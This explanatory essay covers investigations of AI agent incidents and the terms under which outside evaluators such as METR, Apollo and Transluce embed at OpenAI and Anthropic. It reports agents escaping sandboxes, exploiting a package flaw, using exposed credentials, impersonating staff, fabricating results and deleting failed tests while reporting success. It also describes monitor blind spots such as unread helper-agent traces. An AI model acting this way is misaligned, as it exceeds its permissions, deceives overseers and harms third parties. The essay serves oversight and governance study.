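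The reply is convincing about the evidence but much less so about the questions. OpenAI gave the investigators far more data than it had first planned, but the dates and the seven questions stayed the same. Other developers most need to know whether their own training could produce the same behaviour, and they have only OpenAI's word on that.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of how AI companies should investigate incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already collected 44 incidents from several developers, so it did not regard the Hugging Face incident as isolated.

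Investigators would establish what happened: which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further. They would also look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its source.

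| What METR proposes | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
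| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. If a model trained without impossible tasks no longer tried to break out of its sandbox, that would be strong evidence that those tasks were a cause. Transcripts of the incident show what the agents did and wrote, but not which part of their training made them likely to do it.

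Such tests could be expensive and would expose some of what a developer most wants to keep secret. METR accepts that narrower investigations have a place because they can give the public basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was a narrow one. But stopping there would be a mistake, because the flaw in the package service matters only to firms that use that software, while any developer that trains agents on large numbers of automatically scored tasks may be rewarding them for getting around broken tasks.

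### What further searches found

Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. ComplexDiscovery counted four companies in less than three weeks whose models had gone beyond what their cybersecurity tests allowed. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw. Configuration mistakes at Anthropic and Meta had given models under test access to the live internet. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had permitted access to too many sites, and its Kimi K3 model fetched test answers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

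Anthropic disclosed the first three cases from its search of old transcripts nine days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the other companies to look, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. Because the causes varied, a second firm should not search only for the same failure as the first. A company that looked only for new software flaws after reading about OpenAI could easily have missed an open internet connection.

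The searches kept growing. On 28 July OpenAI reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. Two months later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. The two figures measure different things, and many of the episodes may be trivial. But a team of three could not investigate that many the way METR and Redwood investigated one, so companies will need a way to decide which episodes should get that kind of investigation.

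Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, used the public records of a web security service rather than a company's own records of its agents. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents, and evidence that agents had been using the service to get around restrictions on their internet access since at least 6 March, two months before the earliest activity in the incidents already known. Agents had also tried three times to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had traced to OpenAI.

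Public records let outsiders choose their own dates and questions, which METR and Redwood could not do. But these records show only the requests that reached a website, not the reasoning behind them, and often leave doubt about whose agents were responsible. The two kinds of investigation would work best together, with outsiders finding activity that a company has missed or kept quiet about and then asking for the matching transcripts. Some evidence suggests that companies do keep quiet. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months without disclosing it.

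### When the evaluator's own test goes wrong

Independent evaluators run agents too, and their tests can fail in the same ways. According to Moody, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that agents in one of its security tests had created false human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, traced one incident to an evaluation that involved several of its customers, which shows that one mistake by an evaluator can become an incident at several developers at once. The company says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems, and it calls for an urgent discussion of how much internet access models should have during tests before release.

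In October 2026, AI agents looked for weaknesses in the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, and impersonated staff. They did not reach any private data. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events during an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The evaluation involved a company called Trajectory Labs, and Epoch had no part in it. Both organisations published accounts, and Epoch proposed minimum standards for evaluators. Developers are well placed to enforce such standards, because they can refuse to give a model to an evaluator that doesn't meet them.

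## Evaluators inside AI companies: access, redaction and publication

METR and Redwood Research began work at OpenAI eight days after the company announced that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and records, even when no incident is known. They could find failures that the developer has missed and near misses that it would never have announced.

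Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere its staff use the model. Outsiders cannot learn about those procedures just by sending prompts to a finished model.

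Older contracts also gave developers control over what evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's agreements at the time, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. They defined the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor needed permission even to describe the limits on its work. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors published reports under these terms.

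### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted them to verify safety practices, report incidents and assess training as well as finished models, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

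Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

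Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit. The objection about authority seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat embedded evaluators as regulators. It matters less for their usefulness to other firms, which depends mostly on what they can see and publish.

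### From agreement to published report

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, describes how an assessment is meant to proceed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, first agreed with OpenAI to assess the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Before the work starts, OpenAI must approve each member of the assessment team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

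The team then spends six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, working on devices OpenAI provides. It can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning text. It can also examine selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will describe what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. METR's repeated requests for more transcripts during the Hugging Face investigation show how valuable it can be for evaluators to be able to make further requests.

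Transluce writes the report and keeps editorial control. OpenAI receives a copy before release and can request redactions. If the two disagree, Transluce raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

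The other three assessors have different jobs. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether a model's reasoning text would reveal such an attempt. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, METR would set its own priorities within that run and sample the run's checkpoints (saved versions of the model), transcripts and monitoring records. This is a considerable step forward from the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR could not look into how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

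Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but other firms should expect to learn less from it than from an assessor whose main product is a public report.

### The terms compared

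Anthropic's arrangement with METR is looser than OpenAI's pilot. Сизов (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. The table compares them with the terms that OpenAI's assessors have described.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | METR has company laptops, office space and internal tools, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Each assessor gets the models, data and records that OpenAI agrees it needs |
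| Payment | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve Transluce's team |
| Employee conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only with pre-approved staff, and can publish what it hears only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
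| Redaction | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information; it can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Unreleased models | Amodei's pledge covers training as well as finished models | Transluce can test at least one but cannot publish results about it; Apollo can examine selected unreleased models |
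| Appeals | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Transluce can take disputes to executives and the board committee |

Both companies let evaluators say that a restriction affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", and it is an improvement on contracts whose terms were confidential.

Critics say that OpenAI's pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships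 with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The missing access could matter a great deal, since OpenAI's own staff had noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator given only selected transcripts and a list of approved contacts could easily have missed those signs, but might have come across them if allowed to read staff messages and talk to anyone.

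The rule on employee conversations could also keep an important fact out of a report. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the monitoring records or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule therefore gives OpenAI the final say on whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's staff know. The case for the rule is reasonable, since the engineer may have misremembered, but an evaluator could guard against that by describing the claim as unconfirmed.

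### Who would see a finding

An invented example shows how widely a finding could be shared under Transluce's terms. Transluce's team notices in old transcripts that an internal-only model sometimes deletes a test it has failed and reports success. OpenAI's own evaluation for deception misses this because its automated grader reads only the model's final message.

Transluce will give the board committee the complete, unredacted findings, which could be enough to get the grader fixed at OpenAI.

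The public would see much less. Transluce can't publish results about an internal-only model, so it would have to look for the same behaviour in a released one. If Transluce found the behaviour there, it could report the finding, though OpenAI might ask it to remove details of how the grader works. Otherwise, Transluce might state publicly only that the restriction had affected its conclusions.

Other developers would see only what the public sees, since the announced terms give them no channel of their own. But they only need to learn that a grader that reads just the last message can miss a deleted test. Publishing that would reveal nothing about the model's abilities or how OpenAI trained it. It would be worth agreeing in advance that evaluators may publish general lessons like this even when the results behind them must stay private.

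If Transluce's restriction on internal-only models had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could have published results only about the small minority of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, not about the research model behind the rest. A developer can reasonably want to keep competitors from learning what its next model can do, but that is a reason to delay publication until the model's release. For models that are never released, the restriction would last indefinitely.

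### What the private evidence changed

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how much readers of the public documents can miss. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

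Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

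Another developer that had read only the public report and copied the monitoring it describes would therefore have trusted that monitoring too much. The review gives that developer a reason to test its own monitors, but without the examples it can't tell which failures to test for. Work by METR staff gives further reasons to test. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and reported several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported a similar result at OpenAI.

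Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after feedback from the company but changed none of their conclusions.

METR's next assessment had much greater access and much heavier redaction. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This is not an agent failure, but the assessment is a good test of how publication works. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had described in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers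 know roughly where the gaps are.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This means Anthropic most wanted to withhold the evidence from the developers best placed to use it. Withholding research methods that could speed up a dangerous race is defensible. But if companies redacted the causes of agent failures for the same reason, other developers would miss warnings they need, because explaining why a training method produced bad behaviour usually reveals something about the method.

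A public summary can also omit doubts expressed in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but also that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

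In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed the company somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also corrected some of the labels on the redactions. One passage that Anthropic had marked as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Readers could not have checked the redactions or their labels without an outsider who had seen both versions, and this kind of check is probably the best argument for letting evaluators comment on redactions one at a time.

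### What evaluators ask for, and what developers want to protect

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks all leading AI companies to let outsiders assess their systems, their practices and any significant incidents of real-world harm. It sets five conditions:

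- Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
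- Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which an evaluator should work, as an example of how to write such terms down, and lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. This should help readers at other firms tell whether an evaluator found no problem or lacked the access to look for one, which they otherwise have to work out from scattered remarks.

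Some of the signatories work for Transluce and METR, and evaluators would benefit if companies had to embed more of them. The signatories signed in a personal capacity, and the conditions are sensible on their merits, but developers also have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Publication can also end a trade secret's legal protection. Anthropic proposes showing evaluators the sensitive material and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about it.

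Security is a serious concern even if the evaluator never publishes a secret, because an organisation that holds confidential information from several developers is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and, later, had systematically probed its infrastructure. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions partly address the security concern, but they also mean that the researchers' own colleagues may not hear of a failure.

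The two sides are closer on redaction than their public statements suggest. The open letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, if the process has a time limit and covers only critical interests. Anthropic's preset categories are compatible with much of this. OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" is much harder to reconcile with the letter, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

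Independence is harder to settle by contract. METR has received free access and computing from companies it assesses. But it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should survive losing any one developer's goodwill. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor is in an awkward position to criticise a developer that recently tried to buy it.

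Independent evaluators with access can still test the wrong things. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Evaluators disagree about what to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute them. Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, thinks this is premature because companies' current claims are too vague to check and leave out important questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra wants evaluators to produce and publish much more evidence about what is happening.

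Cotra's approach looks better for companies that want to learn from one another. Companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. According to Cotra, researchers at AI companies read rivals' papers and risk reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy what works. Learning only that an evaluator found a rival's safety claim sound would help them even less. But Apollo's work could also help companies learn from one another. One of the claims it will test at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and refuting that claim would mean finding a real incident, which Apollo could then try to describe.

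Cotra concedes that complete openness is not achievable. The Hugging Face report explained its methods in an appendix but did not include the investigators' prompts or code. Another developer could follow the reasoning but would have to build its own tools to repeat the search.

### The dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how safe it is for employees to do so. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

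The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule about sensitive information while doing what they sincerely believe their job requires, especially if nobody has written down what an outside evaluator may be told. Judging who was right requires knowing what information was shared and which rule applied to it. Other employees don't know this either, so the cautious choice for them is to say less.

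OpenAI's pilot, announced five weeks later, has clearer rules, but they are not much more welcoming. Employees on the approved list are allowed to talk to Apollo, which should give them some protection if they are later accused of misconduct. MPR News reports that if someone not on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That may well deter an engineer who is worried about how a manager handled an incident. Mowshowitz notes that former OpenAI safety researchers have called the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

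The open letter asks companies to allow candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. Developers could fix this by promising in writing not to discipline employees for good-faith conversations with an embedded assessor. This would put few secrets at risk because the assessor is already bound to confidentiality.

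## What an evaluator can carry from one company to the next

Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, and METR is also due to assess a training run at OpenAI. Very few outsiders see the internal records of two competing developers. METR has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR learns at one company that a safeguard fails, it may be able to help the others check theirs, even if the first company never allows a public account of the failure.

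### How a lesson travels

The simplest way for an evaluator to share findings between companies is to publish a report, which any firm can read. Apollo Research plans two from its OpenAI pilot, one on whether training encouraged models to subvert the company's controls and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. But a report contains only what the developer has allowed, and a new evaluator may have less freedom than an established one. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports Anthropic's explanation that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to sign off on reports from new ones as they learn how its models work.

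An evaluator can also pool findings from several firms and leave out their names. This protects firms much better in a pool of dozens than in a pool of four. If a report describes a fault at one of four developers, each of the other three can rule itself out, which leaves only three candidates.

Reusable tests reveal much less about where an idea came from. In December 2024 Apollo ran the same set of tests on six leading models to see whether they could scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal against their developers' wishes. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, several could when the tests strongly nudged them towards a goal. Such a test shows a developer whether its own model fails without revealing anything confidential about a rival. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams bring their own methods, such as METR's time-horizon test,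 which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. Transluce can also use some of its own tools and evaluations during its pilot at OpenAI.

An evaluator can't simply reuse the same scenario with every client for years, though, because earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Test set-ups can also have faults. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. It attributed the incidents to the tests' configuration and controls, combined with the growing abilities of recent models. So an environment that safely contained one developer's model last year may not contain another developer's newest model.

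Evaluators also learn what to ask. METR has tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and then OpenAI's, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it has preliminarily agreed to another such test. The work at Anthropic very likely taught METR something useful for the work at OpenAI. A tester who has seen one monitor fail will look harder at the same part of the next one, and can do so without passing on a secret.

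Finally, people carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. Former employees are usually still bound by confidentiality, but they remember which kinds of safeguard tended to fail. This is probably an important way for know-how to spread, and it is the hardest to measure because it leaves almost no record.

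### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The main example of pooling is the Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026. According to The Decoder, METR describes it as the first cross-industry assessment of misalignment risks from agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each supplied their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements it required (Neal & Leroy, 2026).

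METR collected 44 incidents for the part of the report on whether AI agents would attempt harmful actions. It also lists them in an online catalogue, which it updates as it finds new ones. To qualify, an incident must involve an agent taking steps that were clearly against the user's intention. The incidents include sandbox escapes, agents giving themselves more access than they were allowed, and invented results. An agent booking the wrong month because it misread a date wouldn't qualify, so the catalogue covers a much narrower set of failures than Kumar and colleagues' registry.

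METR scores every incident on two scales, overreach and deception. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, from lying to users to choosing an approach because it was less likely to be caught. An agent that uses a colleague's saved password to open a locked file, and then says so in its summary, would score high on overreach and low on deception. An agent that stays within its permissions but makes up test results would score low on overreach and high on deception. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of the 44 incidents involve both.

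Readers can filter the catalogue of pooled cases by source and by model, so they can tell which developer's model was involved in a case. This is more useful to other firms than anonymity would have been, because they can immediately check whether they rent that model. METR also put cases from different developers on the same scales, which lets firms see that sandbox escapes are not limited to one company.

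The two scores measure how bad an incident was, though, not why it happened. A firm that reads about an agent with a high deception score learns that its own monitors might miss something similar, and that a clean log is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong than it seemed. It doesn't learn whether the cause was the agent's training, its instructions or a tool that gave it too much access. The number of incidents also can't show how common such behaviour is, since it depends on what developers recorded and what METR could find.

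Taking part in the report did not protect OpenAI from the Hugging Face incident. The report, published on 19 May, included cases of sandbox escapes, yet over the following weeks OpenAI's on-call staff and managers missed the significance of their agents' messages. The report may well have helped in ways that outsiders can't see. But people who know that agents sometimes escape can still fail to recognise an escape in progress, and a pooled report reaches a company's safety researchers more easily than it reaches the staff on call at the weekend.

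### Two developers without an intermediary

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results in August. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, generally resisted prompts meant to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's tests put models in difficult, high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, to look for behaviour that ordinary testing before release would be less likely to catch.

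Anthropic justified the exercise by saying that designing such scenarios involves so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space". This seems right, and it is a reason for companies to exchange tests even if they trust their own. A developer watches its own evaluations while training its models, so a rival's evaluations are more likely to find something the developer never thought to look for.

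The two rivals didn't obviously use the exercise to make each other look bad, since OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests. Neither company had to open its internal records, so they also didn't need a third party to hold both companies' secrets.

Cross-testing could do little to spread knowledge of incidents, because Anthropic could see how o3 behaved in a simulation but not what OpenAI's agents had done on OpenAI's own network. Cross-testing two public models would not have revealed the message board that internal agents used during internal tests in 2026. It is a good way to exchange ideas for tests, and developers could easily repeat it, but someone still has to read the transcripts.

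### Conflicts of interest

The people best able to carry lessons between companies tend to have ties to those companies, which also make readers doubt their independence. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for working conditions, includes a question about whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that the question doesn't cover people who have just left, recently finished consulting work, or have a job offer pending. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No". The researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR didn't appear in the Frontier Risk Report's checklist either.

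Rules in other fields cover a longer period. The journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose within the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 should have a similar period, and adding one would place almost no burden on evaluators.

AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to be free of organisational and financial control by the developer under assessment, but it doesn't expressly bar control by a rival. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but OpenAI has an understandable reason to care about what Goodfire's staff remember from their work there.

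Funding raises similar questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, has a policy of refusing cash from leading developers and their executives but accepting free use of models from six companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Accepting similar support from several competitors is at least better than depending on one.

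Requiring people to disclose their ties to a company limits learning much less than excluding them does. Evaluators could borrow a rule from American heart associations. Someone with a relevant tie to a company, or to its competitor, may join the discussion of a guideline but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under the same rule, a former OpenAI researcher at METR could suggest where to look inside OpenAI and leave the conclusions to colleagues. A complete ban would lose those suggestions without making the conclusions any more impartial.

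### Cooling-off periods and exclusivity

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a wait between two roles that might conflict, such as assessing a developer and then joining its rival. AI secrets can become outdated quickly, so even a few months may remove much of the commercial value of knowing how a company trained a particular model. A fault in how a company monitors its agents may last longer, so a short wait can protect the secrets while much of what the evaluator learned about the fault remains useful.

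Developers have discussed further restrictions on evaluators. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), people familiar with the negotiations said the companies feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal would have the developer's employees observe the evaluators as they work. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

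The rule's effect depends on whether "evaluators" means individuals or organisations. If it means individuals, METR could easily comply by keeping its six people at Anthropic and sending others to OpenAI. If it means organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies, and no single evaluator could then compare current practice at both from the inside.

Working for one client at a time could also make evaluators less independent. Bak-Coleman complains that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and that AEF-1 can't fix this. An evaluator with five clients can risk annoying one of them, but if it has only one, a critical report could leave its embedded staff with nowhere to work. That would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they assess.

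Limiting each evaluating organisation to one developer at a time would also create a practical problem. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but few organisations have staff who can do this work well. Under such a limit, some developers would have to wait or use evaluators who were still learning.

### A monitor with a blind spot

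Suppose an evaluator finds that firm A's monitor reads the main agent's trace but not the traces of the helper agents it gives parts of a task to. If a helper deletes a file it shouldn't, the monitor receives only a message that the job is done. The evaluator tells firm A, which starts on a fix. The evaluator's contract with firm A makes all non-public information confidential and gives the firm two months to repair a problem before the evaluator publishes. A month later, the same evaluator begins work at firm B, which also uses helper agents.

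| What the evaluator might do at firm B | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tell staff about the gap at firm A | No | The finding is confidential, and leaving out the name may not hide it |
| Show a trace from firm A, or a test built from one | No | Even an edited trace can reveal tools and tasks |
| Run a test of helper agents that it already used before firm A | Yes | Nothing in the test came from firm A |
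| Write a new test for the same gap with invented data | Perhaps | The contract may restrict the use of what it learned, as well as disclosure |
| Ask which agents' traces the monitor reads | Perhaps, or yes if it asks every client | The question could otherwise point back to firm A |
| Report the same gap if it finds one at firm B | Yes, to firm B | The evidence comes from firm B's own systems |
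| Publish the general lesson | Not yet | Firm A has another month to fix the problem |

The uncertain rows matter most. Confidentiality agreements often forbid using information for any purpose except the agreed one, so asking firm B a question based on what the evaluator learned at firm A could break the contract, even if the evaluator never mentions firm A. Lawyers could argue about whether the question came from a secret or from general experience, and a cautious evaluator might not ask it. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by keeping a standard list of questions for all clients and getting each developer to agree in writing that the evaluator may add questions about general kinds of failure. Firm A would give up very little, since "does the monitor read the helpers' traces?" reveals nothing about its models.

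The delay is harder to judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible where publication would help an attacker, but it leaves firm B exposed, and an agent could exploit the flaw without any attacker. A contract could delay only the public report and let the evaluator raise the general problem privately with other developers during the two months.

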